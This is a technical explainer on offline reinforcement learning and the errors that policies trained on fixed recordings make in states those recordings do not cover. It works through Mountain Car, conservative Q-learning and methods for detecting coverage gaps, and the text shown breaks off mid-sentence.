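# Using rules to guide policies learned from fixed data in states the data do not cover

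## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Usually it learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead has to derive a good way of acting solely from a fixed set of recordings of people, an older controller or another program at work. The recordings never cover every situation, and the program can behave badly in those they leave out. One proposed solution is to ask somebody who knows the task to write a few plain rules for those situations, then use the rules to guide either the training or the trained program.

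### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the learner takes an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and the next state s′. "Markov" means the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next, so the learner can ignore the history. The learner produces a policy, which is a mapping from states to actions.

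Rewards can mislead if the learner looks only at the next one. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides network service to a crowd on a low battery. Staying put earns the most reward right now, but the drone that flies off to recharge may earn more over the whole mission. Learners therefore maximise the return, which adds up all future rewards and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

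r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a bit more than a third as much as an immediate one.

The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. With good action values, a learner can choose the action with the highest value in each state, known as the greedy action. In modern systems, a neural network called the critic estimates these values. Some methods also train a second network to output actions to which the critic assigns high values.

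The critic learns from a relation between neighbouring states, the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′,a′) ]

Here a′ is the action that the policy would take in the next state, and E is the average over any randomness. The Bellman update turns this equation into a training step. It takes one recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), computes the target r + γQ(s′,a′) from the critic's current estimate, and moves Q(s,a) towards that target. If the reward is −1, γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the next state is −40, the target is −1 + 0.99 × (−40) = −40.6. At the end of an episode there is no next state, so the target is the final reward. Over many updates, information about how episodes end spreads backwards through the data. Errors spread the same way, because the update computes the value of one state from an estimate of the next.

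### Why anyone learns from recordings

Trials can be expensive or dangerous. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cites robotics and education as fields where they are expensive, driving as one where they are dangerous, and health care as one where they are both. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and would not allow a half-trained one to do so. But hospitals have treatment histories that list the symptoms, the physician's choice and the outcome. Similarly, a company with a sales chatbot has logs of human agents doing the same job.

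The learner receives a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), cannot add to it, and must produce the policy that earns the highest return in the real environment. Ordinary algorithms sometimes do well on such a dataset. Levine and colleagues mention a robot-grasping system, QT-Opt, that learned an effective strategy from about 500,000 logged grasps, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably.

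When a learner that can experiment overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. An offline learner cannot try the action, so it never gets the result that would correct its estimate.

### Imitation and value learning

The simplest way to use recordings is to copy them. Behaviour cloning, the standard form of imitation, trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It needs no rewards or critic, but it does need good demonstrations, because copying a mediocre driver produces a mediocre policy. Value learning uses the rewards to work out which recorded actions turned out well, so in principle it can combine the good stretches of several flawed recordings into a policy better than any one of them.

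In practice the contest is closer than that suggests, and the reason has a lot to do with missing states. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derived limits on how far each kind of learner falls short of the best policy. Part of their analysis concerns perfect expert data, where a clone's only losses come from states that the expert's recordings happen not to include. They proved that for any learner at all there is some environment in which the expected loss is at least of the order of

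|S| · H / N

where |S| is the number of states, N the number of recorded transitions and H = 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the discount lets the learner look. More data shrinks the loss. A cleverer algorithm does not, at least in the worst case, because in a state with no data and no assumption linking it to other states both the clone and the value learner can only pick an action at random.

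The result is limited in scope. Kumar and colleagues also showed that value learning can beat cloning even on near-perfect demonstrations if the task has some helpful structure, such as having only a few states that require exactly the expert's action. Neural networks also extrapolate from known states to new ones, sometimes well, rather than choosing actions at random. Still, the theorem shows that a human-written rule would have to contribute information about the missing states that no processing of the dataset can supply.

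### An unseen action is a different problem from an unseen state

A dataset can have two kinds of gap, which people often confuse when discussing offline learning. An unseen action is missing from the data for a state that the data include. For example, the recordings might include a bend in the road where no driver braked. An unseen state is missing from the data entirely, such as a road that no recorded driver took. Researchers call these out-of-distribution actions and out-of-distribution states.

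*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes precisely between unseen actions and unseen states. It defines a state's behavioural support as the set of actions that appear in the dataset at that state with more than some small probability. A known state has at least one action in its support, and an unseen action is one outside that set. An unseen state has no actions in its support, so telling a learner to stay close to the recorded actions gives it no guidance there.

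The two gaps also cause problems at different times. Unseen actions interfere with training. The Bellman target contains Q(s′,a′), and a′ comes from the policy being trained, which may favour an action that was never recorded in s′. The critic has no data on that action, so its estimate can be wrong, and this error is called extrapolation error. Suppose that in the earlier example the best recorded action in the next state is worth −40, but the critic assigns −10 to an untried one. The target rises from −40.6 to −10.9, and the policy learns to steer towards that state in order to take an action the data do not support. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, sorts the common defences into keeping the policy near the recorded actions, excluding untried actions from the target, and pessimism, which means deliberately lowering the values of actions that the data do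 not support.

Unseen states cause harm when the policy runs. Levine and colleagues argue that they do not affect training, because the updates evaluate the critic only in states from the dataset. This holds as long as every next state in the data is also the starting state of some transition there. Gangopadhyay, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge for handling Limited Data in Offline RL*, note that standard methods rely on this assumption and that it fails when a region is removed from the data. If a transition ends just inside the removed region, its target depends on the critic's estimate for a state it was not trained on.

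How would a policy come to be in an unseen state in the first place? Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, list three routes:

- The policy takes an action that the data do not support, and the action leads somewhere new.
- Chance does it. The episode may start in a state outside the dataset, or a well-supported action may have an unusual result.
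- Something outside the system intervenes, such as a gust of wind or a person who bumps into the robot.

Only the first is the policy's own doing, so a policy that never strays from the recorded actions can still end up off the map. (With continuous quantities such as position, hardly any state recurs exactly. What counts is whether the policy enters a region where the dataset has no density.)

Once a policy reaches states the data do not cover, its mistakes tend to accumulate. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about policies trained to imitate an expert. Suppose such a policy errs with probability ε per step on states like those in its training data, over an episode of H steps. Each mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states, where its error rate may be higher than ε and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The best upper bound on the total number of mistakes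 therefore grows with H²ε. If the learner could visit those states during training and ask the expert what to do, the bound would grow only with Hε. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 40 mistakes and 0.2, ignoring a constant factor. These are worst-case figures, and some tasks allow a policy to recover from its mistakes.

Researchers have studied unseen actions more than unseen states. In 2020 Levine and colleagues ranked unseen actions among the largest obstacles to offline value learning, and most of the algorithms that followed tried to address them. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, later varied the amount and kind of data across eight simulated environments, including locomotion, mazes and manipulation. They found that existing methods often already act about as well as they can in states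 the data cover, and that accuracy in new states at test time frequently limits performance. Ni and colleagues (2026) still describe training for unseen states as rare.

### Mountain Car, with a hole in the data

A small task makes all of this concrete. Mountain Car goes back to Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis: a car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation specifies the current standard version. The state has two variables, a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions: push left (0), do nothing (1) and push right (2). At every step the simulator computes

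velocity ← velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

position ← position + velocity

The first product is the engine's push and the second is gravity's pull. At position 0, partway up the right-hand slope, gravity pulls the car back with 0.0025 and the engine pushes it forward with only 0.001. A car that starts at rest near the bottom and always pushes right therefore stalls well short of the flag at 0.5 and rolls back. To reach the flag, it must first climb the left slope and gain speed on the way down.

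Each episode starts with the car at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4 and ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. The reward is −1 per step, and the score is the total reward. Scores nearer zero are better, and a car that never reaches the flag gets −200.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues took recordings of an expert, a well-trained policy, driving this car. They kept 10% of the samples and then removed every state with a position above −0.8. As described, this leaves only a strip at the far left of the valley, less than a quarter of the track. The remaining data include neither the flag nor any of the starting positions, so a policy learned from them begins every episode in an unseen state.

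The remaining rewards are also nearly useless. Every remaining transition has a reward of −1, and none ends at the flag. With γ = 0.99, a critic that gave −100 to every action in every state would satisfy the Bellman equation on all of these transitions, since −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100. The only evidence of good driving left in the data is therefore the expert's choice of action in that strip. Suppose the learner picks up "push right" there, which works high on the left slope, and applies it to the rest of the valley. The car would then stall from the starting positions.

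Someone who has watched the task for a minute can supply the missing knowledge. Gangopadhyay and colleagues' rule pushes the car left to gain momentum if it is at the bottom of the valley and moving slowly, and otherwise pushes it right. As a decision tree, the rule compares position with −0.5 and velocity with 0.01. It is crude, with the same thresholds however the car reached its position, and on its own it averages −159.9, well short of expert driving. But it covers the starting positions, for which the reduced dataset has no data.

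The task is to combine the leftover recordings with a rule of this kind into a policy that acts sensibly at positions above −0.8, and to show that it does. Showing this is easier here than in a hospital because the deleted recordings still exist, so a tester can compare the policy's actions with the expert's in any state those recordings contain.

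## Why learned values and actions fail in unseen states

In the reduced Mountain Car data, the expert's car climbs the left slope, turns round and heads back towards the valley. The data end as the car crosses position −0.8, so the Bellman update for the last transition has to use a guess for the value of the next state.

### How a guess gets into the recorded values

Suppose the best action in the unseen next state is really worth −20. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, that puts the car about 22 steps from the flag. The critic happens to output −5, as if the flag were about five steps away. The update computes the target

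−1 + 0.99 × (−5) = −5.95

when the right target is

−1 + 0.99 × (−20) = −20.8

The critic now overrates the recorded action by almost 15 points, and the error can't be detected from the dataset. The recorded transition is accurate, and the training loss falls as the critic's estimate approaches the wrong value. The error also affects other transitions. Every run through the strip ends by leaving it, so every value inside the strip depends on the critic's guesses at the exit.

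Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They wrote mainly about unseen actions, but their definition covers any pair of state and action that the data lack. They showed what happens when the critic is a table with one entry per state and action. Q-learning, the standard algorithm whose target uses the highest-valued next action, converges on fixed data to the solution of a slightly different environment. In that environment, any unrecorded pair ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table. If the table starts at zero, entering a state outside the Mountain Car data gets the same value as reaching the flag. A neural network does not keep its initial values, because training on recorded states changes its output everywhere, but no data determine what its output for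 an unseen state becomes.

A critic's guesses can be too high or too low, but the target uses the largest one, so it tends to be too high. Suppose an unseen state has three actions, all truly worth −20, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. The average error is zero. The largest estimate, however, is −15 unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight. Its expected value is therefore −16.25, which is 3.75 too high, and this bias grows with the number of actions. In a known state, at least the estimates for the recorded actions are based on data, whereas in an unseen state all of them are guesses.

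The maximum also favors overestimates one step earlier, in the recorded state before the unseen one. If the critic underrates the unseen state, the greedy action in that recorded state may lead elsewhere, and then the error goes no further, though the policy may miss a good route. If the critic overrates the unseen state, the greedy action leads there and the error passes back another step. Discounting shrinks the error slowly. An overestimate of 15 still adds 13.6 to the value of a state ten steps earlier and 9.1 to one fifty steps earlier, as long as the greedy actions in between lead to the unseen state.

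Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this spread into an inequality. Let ζₖ(s,a) be the critic's total error after k rounds of updates, and δₖ(s,a) the fresh error from round k, meaning how far the critic missed its own target. Then

ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′) ]

Each round adds new error to the worst error in the next state, discounted by γ. If the new error is at most δ everywhere, the total can reach δ/(1−γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99. Where there are no data, δ has no obvious limit, because training never directly reduces the error there. The same paper illustrates this in a small grid world where the goal is at the bottom left but the recorded behaviour heads for the bottom right. Ordinary updates carried large errors from rarely visited cells into well-covered ones.

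Neural networks also create a feedback loop. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues) describes it for teams of agents, but it works the same way for one. Updating a recorded value changes the network's parameters, which changes its outputs for unrecorded pairs, and the next round of targets uses those outputs. Suppose that raising a recorded value by 1 also raises the guess for the next state by g. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next target then rises by 0.99g. If g is above roughly 1.01, each change is larger than the last and the values grow without limit.

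Value estimates have diverged in this way in experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, an algorithm with a critic and a separate policy network, on fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two learners trained simultaneously on the same data, but only one of them chose the actions used to collect it. The other did worse in every trial. In another test, the data were a million transitions from an expert. The learner soon drifted to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Kumar and colleagues found in 2019 that adding more expert data did not fix a similar failure on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the returns were negative but the estimated values were enormous.

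These results come from algorithms with no protection against extrapolation error, and they mostly concern unseen actions. Later algorithms have that protection, but *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) still cites error propagation and overestimation from taking the maximum as reasons to look for another way to estimate values.

### Pessimism stops at the edge of the data

The best-known protection is conservative Q-learning, or CQL, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a penalty to the usual loss. For a task with a few discrete actions, the loss is

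L = α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_rec) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s,a_rec) − y)² ]

Here a_rec is the recorded action, y is the Bellman target, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Both averages are over the dataset. In the first term, the logarithm of the summed exponentials smoothly approximates the highest action value in the state, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher value than the recorded one. The second term is the ordinary loss, which moves the recorded action's value towards its target.

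Its gradient shows what it does to each action. Write p(a|s) for the softmax weight, exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of exp Q(s,b) over all actions b. For one recorded transition, the derivative of the penalty with respect to Q(s,a) is

α · p(a|s) for an unrecorded action

α · (p(a|s) − 1) for the recorded action

Suppose the critic gives three actions the values 2, 1 and 0, and the recorded action is the third. The softmax weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With α = 1, the derivatives of the penalty are 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. Training moves against the derivative, so it lowers the first two values and raises the third. A step of size 1 on the penalty alone gives roughly 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91, and a second step gives 0.88, 0.50 and 1.62. The recorded action now has the highest value, so a greedy policy would choose it. The value of the overrated first action fell fastest because that action had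 the largest weight.

If a state outside the dataset has the same three values, both averages exclude it. The loss therefore has no term for that state, and the loss's derivative with respect to those three values is zero. The penalty does not correct the critic's outputs there, however inflated they are.

Applying the penalty to states sampled from the gap could discourage the policy from entering it, but would not help the policy choose an action if it got there anyway. These states have no recorded action whose value the penalty could raise, so it would only lower all three values, the highest fastest, until they were nearly level.

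CQL's penalty affects unseen states indirectly, through the network's shared parameters, which can help or hurt. If the right action in an unseen state is the same as in the neighbouring data, the preference that CQL teaches may help there too. But carrying "push right" from the Mountain Car strip down to the valley floor does harm. When Gangopadhyay and colleagues trained CQL on reduced Mountain Car data, its score dropped considerably, and in unseen states its critic gave high values to actions other than the expert's. They attribute the drop to these overestimates. That fits the mechanism, but it is one illustration on one task, and they did not separate the effect of bad values from that of good values generalising badly.

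Kumar and colleagues deliberately confined CQL's penalty to recorded states, reasoning that training uses the values of unseen actions but never those of unseen states. Their guarantee that CQL does not overestimate its policy's value also covers only states in the dataset. CQL does its intended job well, scoring about 14,000 on the Atari game Q*bert with 1% of a recorded dataset, against 384 for the better of two earlier methods. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces CQL's excess pessimism by using targets that span several steps, but those steps also come from recorded trajectories.

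### The coherent-batch assumption

That reasoning holds only if every next state in the dataset, except those that end an episode, is also the starting state of a recorded transition. Fujimoto and colleagues call such a dataset, or batch, coherent. Complete recordings of episodes are coherent because each step begins where the last one stopped.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the dataset is coherent and the environment has no randomness, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions finds the best policy the dataset can support. That policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data, from any state in the dataset. The starting state must also be in the dataset to avoid extrapolation error over a whole episode.

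The reduced Mountain Car data meet neither condition, because the recordings stop at the edge of the strip and every episode starts outside it. Real datasets can lose coherence in less contrived ways, such as when someone deletes faulty sensor readings, draws a random sample of transitions, or cuts an episode off at a time limit without marking its last state.

The other families of methods are also unreliable in unseen states. Policy constraints rely on a model of the recorded behaviour, which must itself extrapolate in those states. Methods that learn only from recorded actions, such as implicit Q-learning (IQL), never train the policy network on unseen states. IQL's target also includes an estimate of the next state's value, which is a guess if the data do not cover that state.

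Even a perfectly coherent dataset protects a policy only during training. Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 samples from each of two policies trained on HalfCheetah, one with CQL and one with TD3+BC (a policy-constraint method), and plotted the states beside those in the dataset. Both policies tended to reach states outside the data, many of which had extremely low value even if the best possible actions followed. The plot projects states with many more dimensions onto two, so it shows that the policies left the data but is a poor guide to how far they went. Their remedy is to train the policy to return to states in the dataset.

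### Which errors cost return

A critic can be badly wrong about an unseen state without doing any harm. The performance difference identity tells us when it does. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π from the starting states, let π* be the best policy, let Q* be the true action values under π*, and let V*(s) be the highest of these in state s. Then

J(π*) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

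where the states sₜ and actions aₜ come from running π. In words, the lost return is the discounted sum, over the states the policy visits, of the best available value minus the true value of the action it took.

The proof is short. By definition, Q*(sₜ,aₜ) is the expected value of the next reward plus γV*(sₜ₊₁). After substituting this, the term for step t becomes

γᵗV*(sₜ) − γᵗ⁺¹V*(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗrₜ₊₁

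When we add up the steps, the second part of each term cancels the first part of the next, leaving V*(s₀), the return of the best policy, minus the discounted rewards that π collected. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits one of the first statements of the result to Kakade and Langford in 2002. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation to prove a version for any two policies.

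In the earlier transition, the target came out as −5.95 instead of −20.8. If another action in that state is truly worth −18.8 and the critic estimates its value correctly, the policy still takes the overrated action. The critic's error is almost 15, but this choice lowers the return by only 2, before discounting.

In states the data do not cover, the size of the critic's error can matter less than whether it changes which action ranks first. Suppose three actions have true values of −20, −21 and −24. A critic that estimates −5, −6 and −9 is off by 15 each time but still ranks the best action first, so the policy loses no return. If the estimates are instead −20.5, −20.4 and −24, no error exceeds 0.6, but the second action ranks first and choosing it lowers the return by 1. An error in an unseen state therefore reduces return only if the policy reaches that state and the error makes it choose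 a worse action.

Small losses also add up. An expert who reached the flag in 100 steps would have a discounted return of about −63, while a stalled car that collected −1 per step forever would have a return of −100. The stalled car loses 37 points, but the discount weights sum to 100, so its average loss per step is only about 0.37. A tester who looked at any single push might well miss the problem.

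The identity uses true optimal values, which are available only in small or simulated tasks. The action-value gap is a different quantity because it uses the critic's estimates. The identity also averages over the states that the learned policy reaches, so good actions in the dataset's or the expert's states count for little if the policy mostly visits other states.

### Where trained policies go wrong

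Park and colleagues tested in 2024 whether this happens in practice. They asked which of three things holds offline learning back: poor values, a poor method of turning values into a policy, or poor behaviour in the new states that the policy meets when it runs. To isolate the last of these, they defined three errors. Each is the average squared difference between the learned policy's action and the best policy's action, and they differ only in the states they average over:

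- Training error uses the states in the training data.
- Validation error uses held-out states from the same source as the training data.
- Evaluation error uses the states that the learned policy itself visits.

Validation error, the usual test in machine learning, can detect a policy that has merely memorised its data, but not one that acts well in states the data cover and then moves into states they do not. Evaluation error can detect this second failure because, like the performance difference identity, it uses the states the policy itself visits.

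Park and colleagues first trained IQL policies on fixed data for six simulated tasks: two mazes for a four-legged robot, a kitchen with several objects to manipulate, and three tasks for a robotic hand (handling a pen, hammering and opening a door). They then let each policy continue training in the environment and tracked all three errors, using pretrained experts in place of the unknown best policy. They repeated each run with eight random seeds.

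In many of the tasks, the extra practice reduced only the evaluation error, and the training and validation errors often did not change at all. All three errors should have fallen if the offline policies had been choosing poorly in recorded states. Evaluation error also predicted performance better than the other two did. These two findings are the main evidence for Park and colleagues' view that poor choices in new states, rather than in recorded ones, often limit performance.

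A smaller experiment in the same paper also supports this. The researchers trained two imitation policies for a maze on the same information, but for one of them they transformed the position coordinates with a smooth, reversible formula. Training and validation errors were nearly identical, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed that the policies differed substantially in evaluation error and performance.

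The diagnosis has limits, some of which Park and colleagues raise. The squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's measures an action's quality only indirectly, and it fails when there are several good actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle by steering to −1 or to +1 and the expert chose −1, a policy that steers to +1 gets an error of 4, while one that steers to 0 and hits the obstacle gets an error of 1. An imperfect expert also distorts the measure. Park and colleagues suggest using true optimal action values instead, which would bring the measure close to the terms of the performance difference identity. They still found that evaluation error correlated strongly with performance on their tasks.

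Further practice trains both the critic and the policy, so we can't tell from a lower evaluation error which of them had been failing in the new states. Practice also changes which states the policy visits, so the error can fall partly because the policy stops entering difficult ones. Under either explanation, the problem lies outside the recorded states, but we still don't know whether to correct the critic's values or the policy's actions.

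The same study found that the method of turning values into a policy often mattered more than the method of learning the values. On one walking task, with the same value-learning method, a policy that copied recorded actions in proportion to their estimated quality scored 99, while one that followed the critic's gradient and stayed near the data scored 191. This part of the study covered only continuous actions. With discrete actions, as in Mountain Car, a learner can take the action the critic rates highest, and it may have no separate policy network that could fail.

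*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) reports a similar measurement on different states. It compares two methods trained on mediocre HalfCheetah data by the squared difference between their actions and an expert's in the states the expert visits, most of which lie outside the training data. The new method's errors were 0.458 and 0.560 on two datasets, against 0.462 and 0.582 for the older one, which are small differences of about 1% and 4%. A policy that never reaches the expert's states could also score well on this measure and still fail in the states it does reach.

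### What later work disputes

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, give good reason to doubt what the 2024 results might suggest, that value learning is more or less solved wherever there are data. They collected up to a billion transitions for each of four hard simulated robot tasks and removed test goals that might need generalisation beyond the data, so unseen states should have been a minor issue. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, did not fix this.

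They explain this by the build-up of error that the 2019 inequality describes, now over very long tasks. They tested the explanation on a toy lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. Each state has two actions, one that moves the learner forward and one that sends it back to the start. The data covered the states evenly, so gaps in the data could not explain the errors. As the lock grew longer, a learner whose targets looked one step ahead got worse faster than one whose targets looked 64 steps ahead and so passed errors along 64 times less often.

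The two findings are compatible, and the 2025 paper calls itself complementary to the earlier one. Unseen states tend to decide the result on moderate tasks with patchy data, but the learned values can go wrong even with excellent coverage when tasks are very long. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) also identifies value learning as a key bottleneck on complex, long tasks. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon by learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data.

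Researchers also disagree about pessimism. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, argue that existing methods are too strict about values outside the data, and they estimate those values by smoothing from recorded neighbours. Duan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view. They prove that a small update to a recorded action's value changes the value of a sufficiently close unrecorded action almost as if the learner had updated that action directly. The error grows with the distance between the two actions. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, hold that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it respects the symmetries of the task.

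So "outside the data" is too crude a category, because a guess just beyond a recorded example may be usable. But Duan and colleagues' proof covers only nearby actions in a state that the data contain. Yao and colleagues work with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses the recorded points. For the Mountain Car strip, this region stops at −0.8. The car starts at least 0.2 to the right of that point, where the action that worked on the slope no longer works.

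## Finding the gaps in the data and the remedies that need no rules

The gap in the Mountain Car data has a known edge, at position −0.8, because the experimenters cut the data there. Ordinary recorded data has no marked edge, so someone has to find which states it covers before deciding how to handle the gaps.

### Checking what the data cover

Mountain Car has two state variables, position and velocity, so a plot is enough to show the gaps in the data. A tester can divide each variable into 20 bins and count the recordings in each of the 400 cells. With the reduced data, every cell with a position above −0.8 would be empty, including those where episodes start.

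This stops working as variables are added. The four-legged robot in Park and colleagues' maze has a state made up of 29 numbers, two for its position and 27 for its body. Dividing each number into ten bins would make 10²⁹ cells, and even ten million transitions would leave almost all of them empty. Testers therefore compress the data first. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) maps the recorded pairs of state and action from three robot tasks to a low-dimensional space and estimates their density on a 100 × 100 grid. It also sorts the pairs into clusters and checks whether a few clusters hold most of them. For two of the three robots, data from a mediocre policy covered a wider range of states and actions than data from an expert.

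Summarizing a dataset can hide gaps in it. Suppose a driving dataset contains fast cars on dry roads and slow cars on wet ones. Separate plots of speed and road condition would both look full, even though no recording shows a fast car on a wet road. A single summary number hides even more. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a paper on scheduling, counts the distinct state-action pairs in a dataset and divides by the count for a reference dataset. This ratio measures breadth but doesn't show which states are missing.

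Another check measures the distance from a state to the nearest recorded ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short routine that computes the average distance from an action to its k nearest recorded actions, and advises taking the state into account in real systems. The distance depends heavily on the units. In Mountain Car's raw units, two cars at the same spot moving at full speed in opposite directions are 0.14 apart, which is less than the 0.2 between two parked cars at −0.6 and −0.4. Dividing each variable by its range gives much more sensible distances of 1 and 0.11.

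Distances also become less informative in many dimensions. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are on average 0.52 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. In a 29-dimensional cube the average is 2.2 and the standard deviation is still about 0.24, so nearly all points are about equally far apart. Real robot states vary in fewer independent ways, which weakens the effect. A short distance may also mean little for the task, since two points on either side of a maze wall are close together but many steps apart. Changing how states are encoded also changes every distance, as with Park and colleagues' two encodings of the same maze positions.

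One way to find gaps is to train several critics on the same data from different random initial weights and compare their outputs. The outputs should agree where the data determine the values, so wide disagreement suggests a gap. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data cover a state, because critics with the same architecture and data can extrapolate in the same wrong way. For example, they could all output −100, the value that fits the reduced Mountain Car data, for states missing from that data.

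Algorithms that use such ensembles have a mixed record. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues, the ensemble method EDAC totals 841.1 on nine locomotion datasets, more than any method without an ensemble. But it scores zero on all six datasets from the ant maze, which uses the four-legged robot. Another ensemble method, RORL, totals 390.3 on the same six datasets, so using an ensemble can't fully explain EDAC's zeros.

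None of these checks considers whether the policy ever enters the gap. Theorists use a concentrability coefficient, which *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) describes as a measure of how well the dataset covers the state-action pairs a policy visits. It is usually the largest ratio of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data. A policy that spends 2% of its time in a region with 0.01% of the data has a coefficient of at least 200. In the reduced Mountain Car data, the coefficient is infinite for every policy because every episode starts where there are no data.

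Nobody can compute this number exactly for the best policy, because nobody knows what that policy is. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a practical substitute, which is to run the candidate policy in a learned model of the environment and train a classifier to tell the resulting pairs from the recorded ones. The overlap is good if the classifier does no better than chance. Otherwise, the pairs it confidently assigns to the policy show where the data are thin. This test can fail because the model learned from the same incomplete data, so it may wrongly predict that the policy stays out of the gap. With many variables, the classifier can also separate the two sets by a trivial difference, such as slightly smoother sensor readings in the model.

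The same work recommends leverage scores, which measure how poorly the data represent a state's direction in the learner's feature space. The scores are only as reliable as the features. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) instead estimates the densities of the data by fitting one diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from samples) to the recorded states and another to the actions recorded in each state.

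An easy way to find gaps without a policy is to look for places where the recorded transitions break off. In a coherent dataset, every next state that doesn't end an episode is also the starting state of another transition. A tester can therefore list the next states that don't end an episode and have no transition starting nearby. In the reduced Mountain Car data, this would pick out the crossings at −0.8. The check finds the edges of a gap but not its extent, and deciding what counts as "nearby" raises all the problems with distance again.

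### Collecting broader data

Recording more data can fill the gaps, but expert recordings are narrow, and the exploratory actions that reach new states are often bad. Park and colleagues tested whether coverage or quality matters more. They added varying amounts of random noise to experts' actions, recorded the resulting data, and trained IQL policies on it for the ant maze and for a robotic hand that handles a pen. Performance generally improved as the noise widened the coverage, even though the recorded actions got worse. They advise prioritizing coverage when collecting data, particularly around states that the best policy is likely to visit.

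How the learner turned values into a policy also mattered. In the maze with little data, it could make full use of the values by following the critic's gradient, but not by copying recorded actions weighted by their estimated quality.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* reports a more extreme result in scheduling, where a learner did well from random solutions and its performance depended on the coverage of the data rather than the quality. The paper attributes this to two features of the problem. The reward at each step tracks the final objective exactly, and every schedule takes the same number of steps to build. Mountain Car has neither feature, so random driving there could be much less useful. A car that pushes at random may never reach the flag within 200 steps.

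More of the same data may do little to fill the gaps. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on recordings from several tasks and tested them on new ones. In a simulated warehouse, extra recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks, but performance on new tasks levelled off. Adding more kinds of task helped much more. The study tested new tasks, not missing states within one task, so it supports the point only by analogy. In Mountain Car, a million more recordings from the far-left strip would still leave out the valley floor.

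This remedy requires going back to the environment and being able to tolerate bad actions there. When that is possible, it is the best choice because it replaces guesses with observations. It doesn't suit a hospital, which can't add random noise to its prescriptions.

### Adjusting the policy while it runs

Park and colleagues also proposed two remedies for people who can't change the dataset. Both freeze the critic and use it to improve the policy's actions in the states it meets at run time. On-the-fly policy extraction, or OPEX, takes the policy's action a and moves it a little in the direction that raises the critic's value:

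a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s,a)

Here β sets the size of the step. Suppose the critic's value for a steering action is −(a − 0.8)², which peaks at 0.8, and the policy outputs 0.5. The slope there is 0.6, so with β = 0.3 the action becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The other method, test-time training, changes the policy network itself. It collects the states that the policy visits and maximises

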